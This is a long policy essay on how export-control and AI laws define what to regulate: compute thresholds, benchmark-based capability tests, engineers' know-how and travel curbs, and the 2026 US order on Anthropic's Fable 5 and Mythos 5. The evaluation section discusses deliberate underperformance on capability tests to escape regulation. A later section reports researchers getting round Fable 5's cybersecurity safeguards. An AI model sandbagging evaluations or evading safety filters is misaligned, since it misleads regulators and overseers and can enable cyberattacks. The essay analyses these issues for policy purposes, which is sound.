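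A training run of this size is hard to hide from anyone who can inspect the data centre or its records. Erben and colleagues suggest using cloud providers' records, a register of large computing clusters, and protection for whistleblowers, but they admit that thorough verification probably needs new laws or international agreements. A regulator in Brussels has no ready way to detect an undeclared run in a country that doesn't cooperate.

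Parameter count is easier to establish than training compute because anyone who holds the weights can count them, even if the developer has destroyed the training records. But it doesn't measure how much training the model received. A developer can spend 10^25 operations training a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 trillion items of data, or a model with 10 billion parameters on about 170 trillion. A limit on parameters would push developers towards the smaller model, which is also cheaper to run and easier to copy.

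A drafter could instead control whichever models are currently the best. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities is relative in this way, as is the proposal by Erben and colleagues to use compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A drafter could, for example, set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, so that it rises as the largest run grows.

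Relative ranking suits a government that wants to preserve a lead over a rival, but it is a poor way to identify dangerous abilities. A model that can help an amateur attack a water system can still do so after twenty better models have appeared. Erben and colleagues reply that society may adapt in the meantime, for example by using newer AI to strengthen its defences. That is plausible for software flaws, which engineers can patch, but less reassuring for biological weapons, where defence might require vaccines and hospitals.

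### The case against a compute threshold

In 2024, Heim and Koessler defended training compute as a stand-in for capability because the two are related in the most advanced models. Hooker called that relationship "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted", as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The two sides have since moved closer. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, accept that the correlation between capability and the compute used in the initial training run has weakened.

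Better training methods are one reason why a fixed number goes out of date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates their effect with the equation

C = k log F + b,

where C is a model's capability score, F its training compute, and b the contribution of the training method. The researchers estimate k by comparing models of different sizes that share a training recipe. They can then calculate b for each model and see how it changes over time. For a fixed capability, log F equals (C − b)/k, so every improvement in b reduces the compute that a developer needs. The main estimate leaves out distilled models, so it doesn't try to measure what a developer saves by copying from a stronger model.

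*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would therefore take 10^25 in a little over two years at the slowest rate, or in less than seven months at the fastest. No legislature could use a range that wide to write a sensible timetable for lowering a threshold. The paper also warns that governing by compute would probably become infeasible if a dangerous model could one day be trained on a single consumer chip.

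Erben and colleagues answer that companies have usually put the savings into larger models, so compute still identifies the frontier. This is a good defence of a threshold meant to find the leading models, but not of one meant to mark a level of danger. They recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 covers more earlier-generation models than regulators can examine. Someone worried about a particular dangerous skill would want to lower the threshold in response to the same trend.

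Training after the main run further weakens the link between compute and capability. For Llama 3 405B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on example answers took about 1% as much compute as the main run's 3.8 × 10^25 operations. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model of 2025, later training took roughly 20% of the compute budget and improved the model disproportionately. Including that training raises a legal compute count by only a fifth or a quarter, while the model's reasoning may improve far more.

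Small models can also improve a great deal with little additional compute. Developers once needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. In a 2023 experiment that Erben and colleagues describe, Liu and colleagues raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute, and got 63% from a 125-million-parameter model. Both scores are below 80%. Small models also seem to reason less flexibly across subjects, but that limitation may not matter to someone who wants a model for one harmful task.

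Compute used at inference, when a model is answering questions, is the hardest to fit into a definition of an item. A user can let a model reason for longer, or ask it the same question a thousand times and keep an answer that passes a check. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that repeated sampling and longer reasoning might give a model trained with 10^24 operations a capability that would otherwise need 10^26. The figures are illustrative, but the effect is real. The EU, US and UK instruments that Ansari compared attach no duties to inference. The same weights can do more when their holder has more chips, so a law that assigns them one level of capability depends on an assumption about how much compute the holder has.

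Even people who favour strict limits disagree about where to set them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or limiting AI development under international agreements. Four specify thresholds, and these would ban training outright at levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. One also sets a limit of 10^23 for later training, which would deal with some of the cases above.

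Ansari concludes that a compute threshold is useful for deciding which models deserve a closer look but is not enough by itself. That seems right, and the EU AI Act roughly follows this design because the Commission can designate a model that the threshold misses, an option that an export list with a fixed threshold lacks.

### Evaluation as a legal test

A law could instead define a controlled model by its test results. An exporter already has the finished file and can test it before sending it anywhere. But that test comes too late to stop someone from copying the weights during training, and a developer can't know which security rules will apply to a model it hasn't built yet.

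In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) outline a possible version of such a test for the EU. They collected the results of more than 30 models on four benchmarks and used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. They treat that combination as a measure of general capability. To calculate a model's overall score, a regulator would write each result as a fraction of 1, multiply it by the weight below, add the four products and subtract 5.25.

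| Benchmark | Subject | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Difficult science | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 1.98 |

The regulator also chooses a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high belongs in the class. For illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99. A model that got 70%, 50%, 60% and 90% on the four benchmarks would score about 1.37 and be included.

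To save money, they would first run MMLU-Pro alone and release any model that scored below 65%. If the developer of the model in the example could lower its MMLU-Pro result to 64%, the full formula would still give 1.21, well above the threshold, but nobody would calculate it. The cut-offs are illustrative and a regulator could move them, but any early exit based on a single benchmark would give developers a reason to score poorly on it.

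The test also has to be agreed on repeatedly. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. They would drop a benchmark once the three best models score within one percentage point of its maximum, and they already suspected in 2025 that HumanEval no longer separated the leading models. Many models that anyone can download in late 2026 would beat GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Wassenaar, which decides by consensus at yearly meetings, could hardly keep up with a six-month schedule.

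High scores in science and mathematics also don't show that a model can design a weapon. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks*, another study in the Joint Research Centre collection, proposes pairing a test of general capability with benchmarks for particular risks, such as cyber offence, but describes those benchmarks as still in development. They would suit export controls better than a general test, but would be harder to publish, since a detailed test of weapons knowledge may reveal some of it.

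If providers run the test themselves, they need public questions and exact instructions, but a model may have seen public questions in training. A government laboratory could keep its questions secret, but it would need access to the model, skilled staff and enough computing power. For a model trained abroad, it might only be able to send questions over a network, if the foreign company allowed it.

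A company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to score badly on a capability test. It might train the model to fail, or run the test without the tools that bring out the model's best performance. Hobbhahn and colleagues would ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch offenders. If the regulator got a much better result with the company's stated method, the regulator's result would count. They also expect companies to avoid low scores because customers would think less of the model.

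Companies advertise their results on mathematics and programming tests, so concern for their reputation is a reasonable safeguard against deliberately low scores. It would not work for a test of help with nerve agents, where a low score is good publicity. Whistleblowers would also have no cheating to report if a model performed worse in tests than in use without its developer intending it. A regulator would need its own specialists to train and prompt the model as a determined attacker might, and would need to use their best result when applying the law.

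Even an honest test result can become outdated if someone fine-tunes the model, connects it to better tools or gives it more time to think. Hobbhahn and colleagues ask only for basic tools in their tests of more independent work because they want to compare models, not find the limit of what each can do. A control on a dangerous ability would need that limit, plus a margin for improvements that nobody has yet discovered. The law could require a new test after every substantial modification, defined by something like the 25% allowance in 4E091, but this would work only if a developer still controls the model and can be ordered to submit it.

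## Knowledge and people as the controlled item

Keeping a model's weights in the country doesn't stop the people who trained it from explaining their methods to foreigners or taking jobs with a competitor abroad. The competitor may then be able to train a similar model without the original weights. A government can restrict this by defining the controlled item to include know-how, as the United States has long done in its deemed-export rule, but that rule covers little of what AI engineers know.

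### The deemed-export rule, step by step

Suppose a company in California makes advanced AI chips and hires an engineer from India. The company first checks whether the information it wants to share is controlled technology. It probably is, because the Commerce Control List includes technology for developing and producing such chips. *15 C.F.R. § 734.13* also covers source code, but not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. Universities face this issue less often. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* advises staff that most university research does not involve deemed exports.

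Next, the company checks whether there has been a release, which under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15* can be as little as a conversation. Letting a foreign person use a controlled machine is not in itself a release. The University of Pittsburgh advises that a foreign person in the United States can operate one without an export licence but may need a licence to receive the technology behind it. A manager who uses a password to open a protected file of process notes for the engineer needs the same authorization as for sending the notes.

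The company then checks the engineer's status. In *Deemed exports*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains that the rule does not apply to naturalized citizens or permanent residents. Refugees and people with asylum are also exempt. For anyone else, the Code of Federal Regulations uses the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. An engineer who was born in India and later became a permanent resident of Canada counts as Canadian. The company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same information to that country.

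Now suppose the engineer joins a laboratory that trains language models, and colleagues explain how they mix the data and keep a long training run from failing. The analysis ends at the first step, because the control list no longer appears to have an entry for AI models that this information could relate to. At most the information is EAR99, so the laboratory can share it with most foreign staff without a licence. Even the former entry for weights would have made little difference, because an engineer can learn how to train a model without receiving its weights.

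General skill in machine learning is not controlled technology, though AI engineers may have controlled knowledge of other subjects, such as chip design or listed hacking tools. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic excluded the company's foreign employees regardless of what they knew.

### What US persons may not support

Another part of the EAR, *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* (eCFR), limits what U.S. persons may do for certain foreign customers, even when no listed technology is involved. The term includes citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, American companies, and anyone in the United States.

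Without a licence, no US person may "support" work on nuclear explosives or missiles in certain countries, or on chemical or biological weapons anywhere. US persons also need a licence to support military-intelligence organisations in China, Russia and several other countries. Support includes any contract, service or job that the person knows "may assist or benefit" such work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that it will deny licences to support military intelligence.

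An American who adapts a model to sort intercepted messages for a Chinese military-intelligence unit needs a licence, even if every method comes from a published paper. The publication exclusion limits a related notice about chip-making but expressly does not limit the main prohibition. BIS applied the prohibition to AI in a May 2025 policy statement, which warned Americans about helping to train models for Chinese companies when they know the models will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

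This rule restricts general skill, since nobody has to show that the engineer's knowledge is special. But whether it applies depends on what the engineer knows about the customer. The same American can teach the same methods to a Chinese online retailer. If the retailer's model later reaches the armed forces, an engineer who had no reason to expect this has broken no rule. The rule also doesn't cover an Indian engineer who leaves an American laboratory when a temporary visa ends and takes a job in Beijing, and who is therefore no longer a US person.

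BIS has gone further for chips by notifying US persons that they need a licence to deliver, authorize the delivery of, or service certain equipment for advanced chip factories in China, even if the equipment is not subject to the EAR. It exempts clerical staff and people who work for companies based in the United States or certain partner countries. In BIS's example, a freelancer can do the work without a licence for a company from one of those countries, but needs one if the company is based elsewhere. As of August 2026, the same section of the EAR contained no similar notice about training AI models.

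In July 2024 BIS proposed that the limits on support also cover other military users, military production and intelligence agencies generally (*End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls*, 2024). The section's text as of August 2026 does not include this extension. An American could therefore advise a Chinese army unit outside military intelligence without breaching this section, though the State Department's arms rules or Treasury sanctions might still forbid it.

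### Rules in five other places

Other governments have also tried to restrict knowledge, and most of them begin with a list of technologies, as the United States does.

| Law or scheme | Is AI named? | What a person may not do |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea: Industrial Technology Protection Act | Not as a field of its own in the lists up to 2025 | Leak a "national core technology" abroad, or export one developed with state funds without approval |
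| Taiwan: National Security Act | Not in the first list, of December 2023 | Steal or disclose trade secrets in a "national core key technology" for a foreign power, mainland China included |
| Japan: Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Not as a general field in the lists up to 2025 | Provide listed technology to a non-resident, or to some residents with foreign ties, without permission |
| Australia: Defence Trade Controls Act, as amended in 2024 | Not as a general field in the lists up to 2025 | Supply listed technology to a foreign person inside Australia without a permit, unless an exception applies |
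| United Kingdom: Academic Technology Approval Scheme | Yes, as a university subject | Begin certain postgraduate study or research without a certificate, if the person's nationality is not exempt |

Australia's rule is the closest to the American one. Before the 2024 amendments, its law covered technology leaving the country but not technology shared with a foreigner inside Australia. The amendments made such sharing an offence, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison. Parliament exempted fundamental research and, for this offence, citizens and permanent residents of about 25 friendly countries, so an Australian laboratory can usually share technology with a German engineer in Australia.

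Japan's approach depends more on a person's ties than on nationality. Companies used to be able to share listed technology freely with foreigners who had lived in Japan for six months or worked at an office there, because they counted as residents. Since May 2022 the law has treated some residents as if they were abroad, including those who are under contract to a foreign government or company, receive a large share of their income from a foreign government, or act on its instructions. A Japanese professor on a foreign government's payroll can therefore fall under the rule, while an Indian engineer settled in Tokyo without such ties does not. Ties seem a better guide than a passport to where knowledge might go, but employers have to find out about them, and people may conceal them.

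In South Korea, anyone who illegally takes a national core technology abroad faces at least three years in prison and, since July 2025, a fine of up to 6.5 billion won. The list of these technologies covers fields such as semiconductors, shipbuilding and robots, and developers of self-driving cars may come under its automotive entries. A separate 2022 law on strategic industries lets companies use contracts to limit designated specialists' moves to foreign competitors. In Taiwan, people who work on a listed technology with substantial government funding need permission to travel to mainland China during the work and for three years afterwards.

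The British scheme is the only one of the five that names AI, and it screens people before they study. The Foreign Office decides whether an applicant's proposed studies could help with weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional military technology. Because this happens before they study, officials don't have to separate dangerous knowledge from ordinary skill in someone who already has both. But the scheme exempts Britons and the citizens of many friendly countries, and it applies mainly to universities, whereas companies train most of the leading AI models.

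### Chinese limits on travel

China's published rules now restrict the movement of people who know about AI, and according to press reports, its informal instructions go much further.

The main published rule is State Council Order 841, which took effect on 15 September 2026. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets the commerce ministry and other central departments bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they violate "export control, technology import-export administration, or other regulations" in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets no maximum length for these bans, though bans for document fraud last between six months and three years. Officials normally have to give written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, but they can withhold notice if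 it might harm national security or a criminal investigation.

Lawyers and trade specialists disagree about how far this power extends. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, conclude that officials cannot bar people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. In *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), the Japanese trade-control association CISTEC sees a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even where no particular law has been breached. The wording on technology supports Song and Guan because it requires a violation, but the phrase "or other regulations" gives officials plenty of room to find one. Song and Guan advise key technical staff, including those in AI, to check before a trip whether their knowledge is covered by controls and to keep a record of the check.

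The Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) found no implementing rules for the power and no reported use of it as of 6 November. Its effect will depend largely on what counts as controlled technology, and the October 2026 draft of China's technology catalogue would add know-how for training models.

China's outbound-investment rules also cover people. Since 1 July 2026, Chinese investors have needed authorization to export restricted technology, and they may not transfer it indirectly by posting technical staff abroad or arranging training, according to investingLive's *China tightens outbound investment rules to curb technology and data transfers* (2026). Washinmura's *Following Manus Controversy, China Issues New Strict Regulations on Outbound Investment* (2026) also mentions cross-border technical guidance.

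Informal instructions reportedly require engineers who have broken no law to ask permission for a holiday, which none of these rules does. In early 2025 officials told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Timsina (2025) summarized in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*. The officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information, or that the United States would detain them as bargaining chips. Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang issued warnings but no formal ban, as GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* points out.

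By May 2026, China required some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval for any foreign trip, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026). Officials chose them for their importance to the country rather than simply for their rank or employer. Some had to hand their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) cites a September Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips.

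The reports rely on anonymous sources, and it is unclear how many people the restrictions affect. If the reports are right, Chinese officials have largely stopped trying to define the restricted knowledge and now restrict the people who have it. An engineer cannot check an unpublished list or argue that a conference talk would contain nothing secret. Taiwan's travel rule is also intrusive, but people can at least read it to find out whether it covers their project.

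### Trade secrets and the Ding case

Trade-secret law protects know-how without a government list. In the United States, a trade secret is information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret and that has economic value because others do not know it. A company largely decides what qualifies by choosing what to write down and how carefully to guard it.

Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, was prosecuted for taking knowledge about how to build the machinery that trains large AI models, rather than the weights of any model. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips, the networking hardware between them, and the software that makes thousands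 of chips work as one supercomputer. Meanwhile, he was founding an AI company in China and told potential investors that he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts, seven of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The defence had argued that the documents were not trade secrets and that Ding "never used them", as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reported. Economic espionage also requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. As evidence of this, prosecutors cited Ding's application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote of helping China reach an international level of computing power.

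Judge Vince Chhabria found this insufficient and threw out the seven espionage convictions on 20 August. He wrote that there was no sign at trial that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stood. They carried up to ten years each, but on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to the case, as Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former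 Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The theft charges had advantages over an export control. Prosecutors did not have to match the documents to a list entry or show that any of them had reached China. But trade-secret law protects the owner, and Google could have published the same documents. The law does not stop a developer from publishing a dangerous method, and once published, the method is no longer a trade secret.

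The case also depended on copied files. Theft is much harder to prove when an engineer leaves with the same knowledge only in memory, and American law protects people who change jobs. A federal court can order a former employee not to use a trade secret, but it cannot block a new job merely because of what the person knows. California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, does not enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor.

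### Rebuilding a model from what people know

The best evidence that personal know-how matters comes from older technologies. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from published articles alone, and those that did succeed had contact with someone from a laboratory that already had a working one. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on interviews with nuclear weapons designers. It argues that their work depends so much on unwritten judgement that, if they stopped practising it and passing it on, their successors would have to partly reinvent the weapons.

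Training an AI model probably requires some knowledge of this kind, such as how to recognise the early signs that a large run is about to fail. If a laboratory lost its weights, or a government withheld them from a rival, the people with this knowledge could build a replacement fastest. China's travel restrictions suggest that its officials believe this.

But the comparison with lasers has limits. Code captures a large part of the work of training a model, and it runs much the same way on any suitable machine. A rival can also develop the skill independently. Bloomberg's report in ThePrint says much of China's best AI talent emerged at its own technology companies and start-ups after ChatGPT's release in 2022. Limits on what foreigners may learn in American laboratories would have done little to stop those engineers. Ding's case doesn't settle the question either, because nobody showed that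 he had built anything with the documents.

Drafters also have trouble separating dangerous know-how from general skill. An engineer who learned to fix unstable training runs on a frontier model will use the same methods on a weather forecasting model. A control-list entry that covers this skill would restrict an entire profession, but one limited to the secrets of the most advanced runs would leave out much of the engineer's useful knowledge.

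Broad limits may also drive away the people a government wants to keep. ThePrint's report warns that Chinese companies may struggle to recruit and retain staff, and that ambitious engineers may move abroad earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important. Rozenshtein argues that in the United States, a control on model weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix a model's flaws and eventually make it hard to attract foreign talent.

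These are predictions, but there is some evidence from scientists in the US. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 US-based researchers of Chinese descent after a series of federal prosecutions over links to China, and 61% said they had thought about leaving the country. Those who thought about leaving may not go, and the researchers were reacting more to criminal investigations than to licensing rules. Still, the survey suggests that suspicion affects many more people than the law formally restricts.

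The United States once tried to keep a scientist's knowledge in the country by force. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his security clearance in 1950 and prepared to return to China. Officials seized his papers and stopped him from leaving until 1955, partly in the hope that his knowledge would go out of date. He then returned to China and went on to lead its missile programme.

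## Access to a running model as the controlled act

Someone who uses a model over a network receives neither its weights nor its developer's know-how, and American officials long treated this as a service outside export controls. But in June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models. The department withdrew the order after eighteen days. In November, BIS restricted remote use of advanced chips by a different legal route.

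### Three opinions on cloud computing

In October 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether it was exporting anything when customers ran programs on its servers. BIS (2009) answered that supplying computing capacity is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality. If a customer sent the results abroad, the provider was not the exporter.

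A provider that also sent customers unpublished software or instructions could still be exporting those. A provider also needed a licence, under the separate rule on what US persons may support, if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere.

BIS issued a second opinion in 2011, on foreign IT administrators who work for cloud providers. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), a provider did not need a deemed-export licence merely because such an administrator maintained its servers, since the provider was not the exporter of its customers' data. Another law firm, Nixon Peabody (2011), observed that the two opinions put the burden of compliance on the customer.

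The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), concerned an online store whose customers use programs on the store's server without downloading them. The bureau found no export of software, because the foreign user sends in data and gets processed data back. Foreign government bodies could therefore use certain restricted encryption programs on an American server without a licence. But the bureau added that "there may be export of technology" in such a service, without explaining when. This leaves room to argue that some answers from an AI model are exports.

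Offering a model through an API closely matches the facts of the 2014 opinion. An advisory opinion is only BIS's reply to one enquirer about one set of facts, and BIS can change its position. But Mayer Brown noted in June 2026 that companies widely relied on all three opinions and that BIS still had them on its website.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, including filters that block requests for dangerous cybersecurity help. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws, and the government learned of their report.

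On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without a public rule. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes the main sentence. The letter required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the models covered by the letter to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

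The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening. Anthropic had about ninety minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

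Checking who logs in would have missed people who reach a model through other software. A bank might build a model into a programming tool that automatically calls the newest version, and a contractor from India could then use the model without opening an Anthropic account. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for such hidden connections and find out which foreign staff could reach the models through them.

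Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He could change the list of organisations at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. This makes sense if the government cared mainly about who the users were, because anyone could sign up for Fable 5, while the organisations approved for Mythos 5 were few and known. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes them as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

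On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to inform it of malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he set no criteria for determining a breach. Commercial access to the models therefore came to depend partly on the developer's conduct, which a list of technologies does not describe.

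### The two legal grounds

Commentators at first had to guess at the legal basis because neither side had published the letter. Reporters who later saw it identified two grounds.

Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

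Four House members from both parties questioned whether the department had used the provision properly. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they pointed to the next paragraph of the same statute, which requires interagency consultation and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that an is-informed letter did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). His response explains BIS's practice with such letters but does not fully answer the members' question about the statute.

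The second ground is section 744.22(b) of the EAR. BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence for an item if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries. The item does not have to be on the control list, which helped the government because it had stopped enforcing its only entry for model weights. But the item does have to be subject to the EAR, and the company must be about to export, re-export or transfer it.

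The order was also far wider than the risk described in section 744.22. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using the section to restrict every foreign person in every country. The government could reply, as BIS did about weights in 2025, that buyers in hostile countries can act through third countries. Opening an account with an AI company under someone else's name is even easier than redirecting a shipment of chips. This argument reasonably supports a wide requirement for customers, but it is much weaker for Anthropic's own engineers from, say, Canada. Lutnick exempted the company's foreign employees from the Mythos restriction after two weeks.

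### Weights, answers or any use

Neither ground establishes what Anthropic was supposedly exporting. Before the letter was public, Rozenshtein wrote that it could be the weights, dangerous answers, or any use of the running model. Each possibility can now be tested against the letter's published wording.

The weights fit the EAR best, because they are information that can be copied and handed over. If Anthropic had sent them abroad, or given an engineer on a work visa access to them, BIS would have had a good argument that the company had exported technology, although officials would still have had to say what the technology was for. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would have affected only some of Anthropic's employees. Lutnick also referred to the "models" rather than their weights. Mayer Brown thinks this may be the first time the department has treated a model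 itself as controlled technology.

A control on answers avoids that difficulty, since the user does receive them. The 2014 opinion also supports this reading to some extent, because under it a cloud service may export technology even when it exports no software. If a model gave a foreign user unpublished instructions for developing a listed hacking tool, BIS could reasonably call that an export. Mayer Brown thinks the department may really have wanted to deal with the models' offensive output, without claiming power over AI models in general.

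Lutnick did not write the order as a control on the model's outputs. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, points out that the published letter mentions no individual outputs. A control on outputs would justify blocking all of them only if Anthropic's filters were too weak, and it would apply equally to any other company whose model produced the same instructions.

The remaining reading is that any use of the model is an export. It fits the order best, but it is also the hardest to reconcile with the regulations. Under the EAR, an inspection is a "release" only if it reveals technology or source code to a foreign person. The essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. Someone who asks Fable 5 to correct an essay sees no weights, architecture or source code. Letting a foreigner operate a controlled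 machine does not in itself release its technology either, and it is hard to see why operating a model should be different.

The government's best reply is probably that a rival can train its own model on enough of another model's answers, a practice called distillation, so selling answers gradually gives away some of what the control was meant to protect. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to object code, the compiled form of a program. The deemed-export rule excludes object code even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it, so BIS has not previously treated the possibility of laborious extraction as enough reason for control.

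The analogy is imperfect, because distilling a model can produce a new one with the abilities that matter without recovering the original's weights. That is a good reason for Congress to restrict some kinds of access. But a single exchange with a chatbot does not release the model's technology, and most users send far too few questions to train another model.

The broad reading is also hard to reconcile with the publication exclusion. The essay suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion because so many people had access to Fable 5. That seems doubtful in the ordinary case, since the public could use the model but not obtain a copy. But if using Fable 5 did reveal its technology, Anthropic had revealed it to anyone who signed up, and it would look more like published technology. This argument wouldn't apply to Mythos 5, which was never open to the public.

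Other American laws restrict services. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia cover some cloud services, and in 2009 BIS reminded providers that they might need a Treasury licence for some customers. But the Harvard essay considers the sanctions statute an even weaker basis for the June order, because Congress has barred its use against "informational materials". Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead put the models in its temporary series for items with no permanent entry, as it did with geospatial software. That would let every developer read the technical parameters and give BIS a defined item, but BIS would still have to show that remote use is an export. China's draft catalogue of October 2026 avoids that problem by exempting API access.

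### The dispute over the risk

The government made its public case mostly through officials' remarks. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that Fable's safeguards could fail in a way that made a cyberweapon usable. Sacks said that Anthropic refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the export control was then a last resort. Kessler told Congress that BIS had acted on the government's own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model, not on a phone call from a company.

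Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and the flaws it exposed were minor. In the company's later tests, several less capable models found the same flaws. Every model the company tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. The company does think the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process.

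These tests are Anthropic's own, and the government has not published its evaluation, so outsiders can't compare the two. If the results are right, this technique added little to what an attacker could already do. The results are weaker evidence of what a better bypass might reach. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, so an official could reasonably worry about the next bypass even if this one was harmless.

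The official accounts are still hard to reconcile. Kessler said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, does this kind of assessment. According to Anthropic, researchers at the center tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Either the government had another assessment, or it decided that even very strong safeguards were not enough for a model with these abilities.

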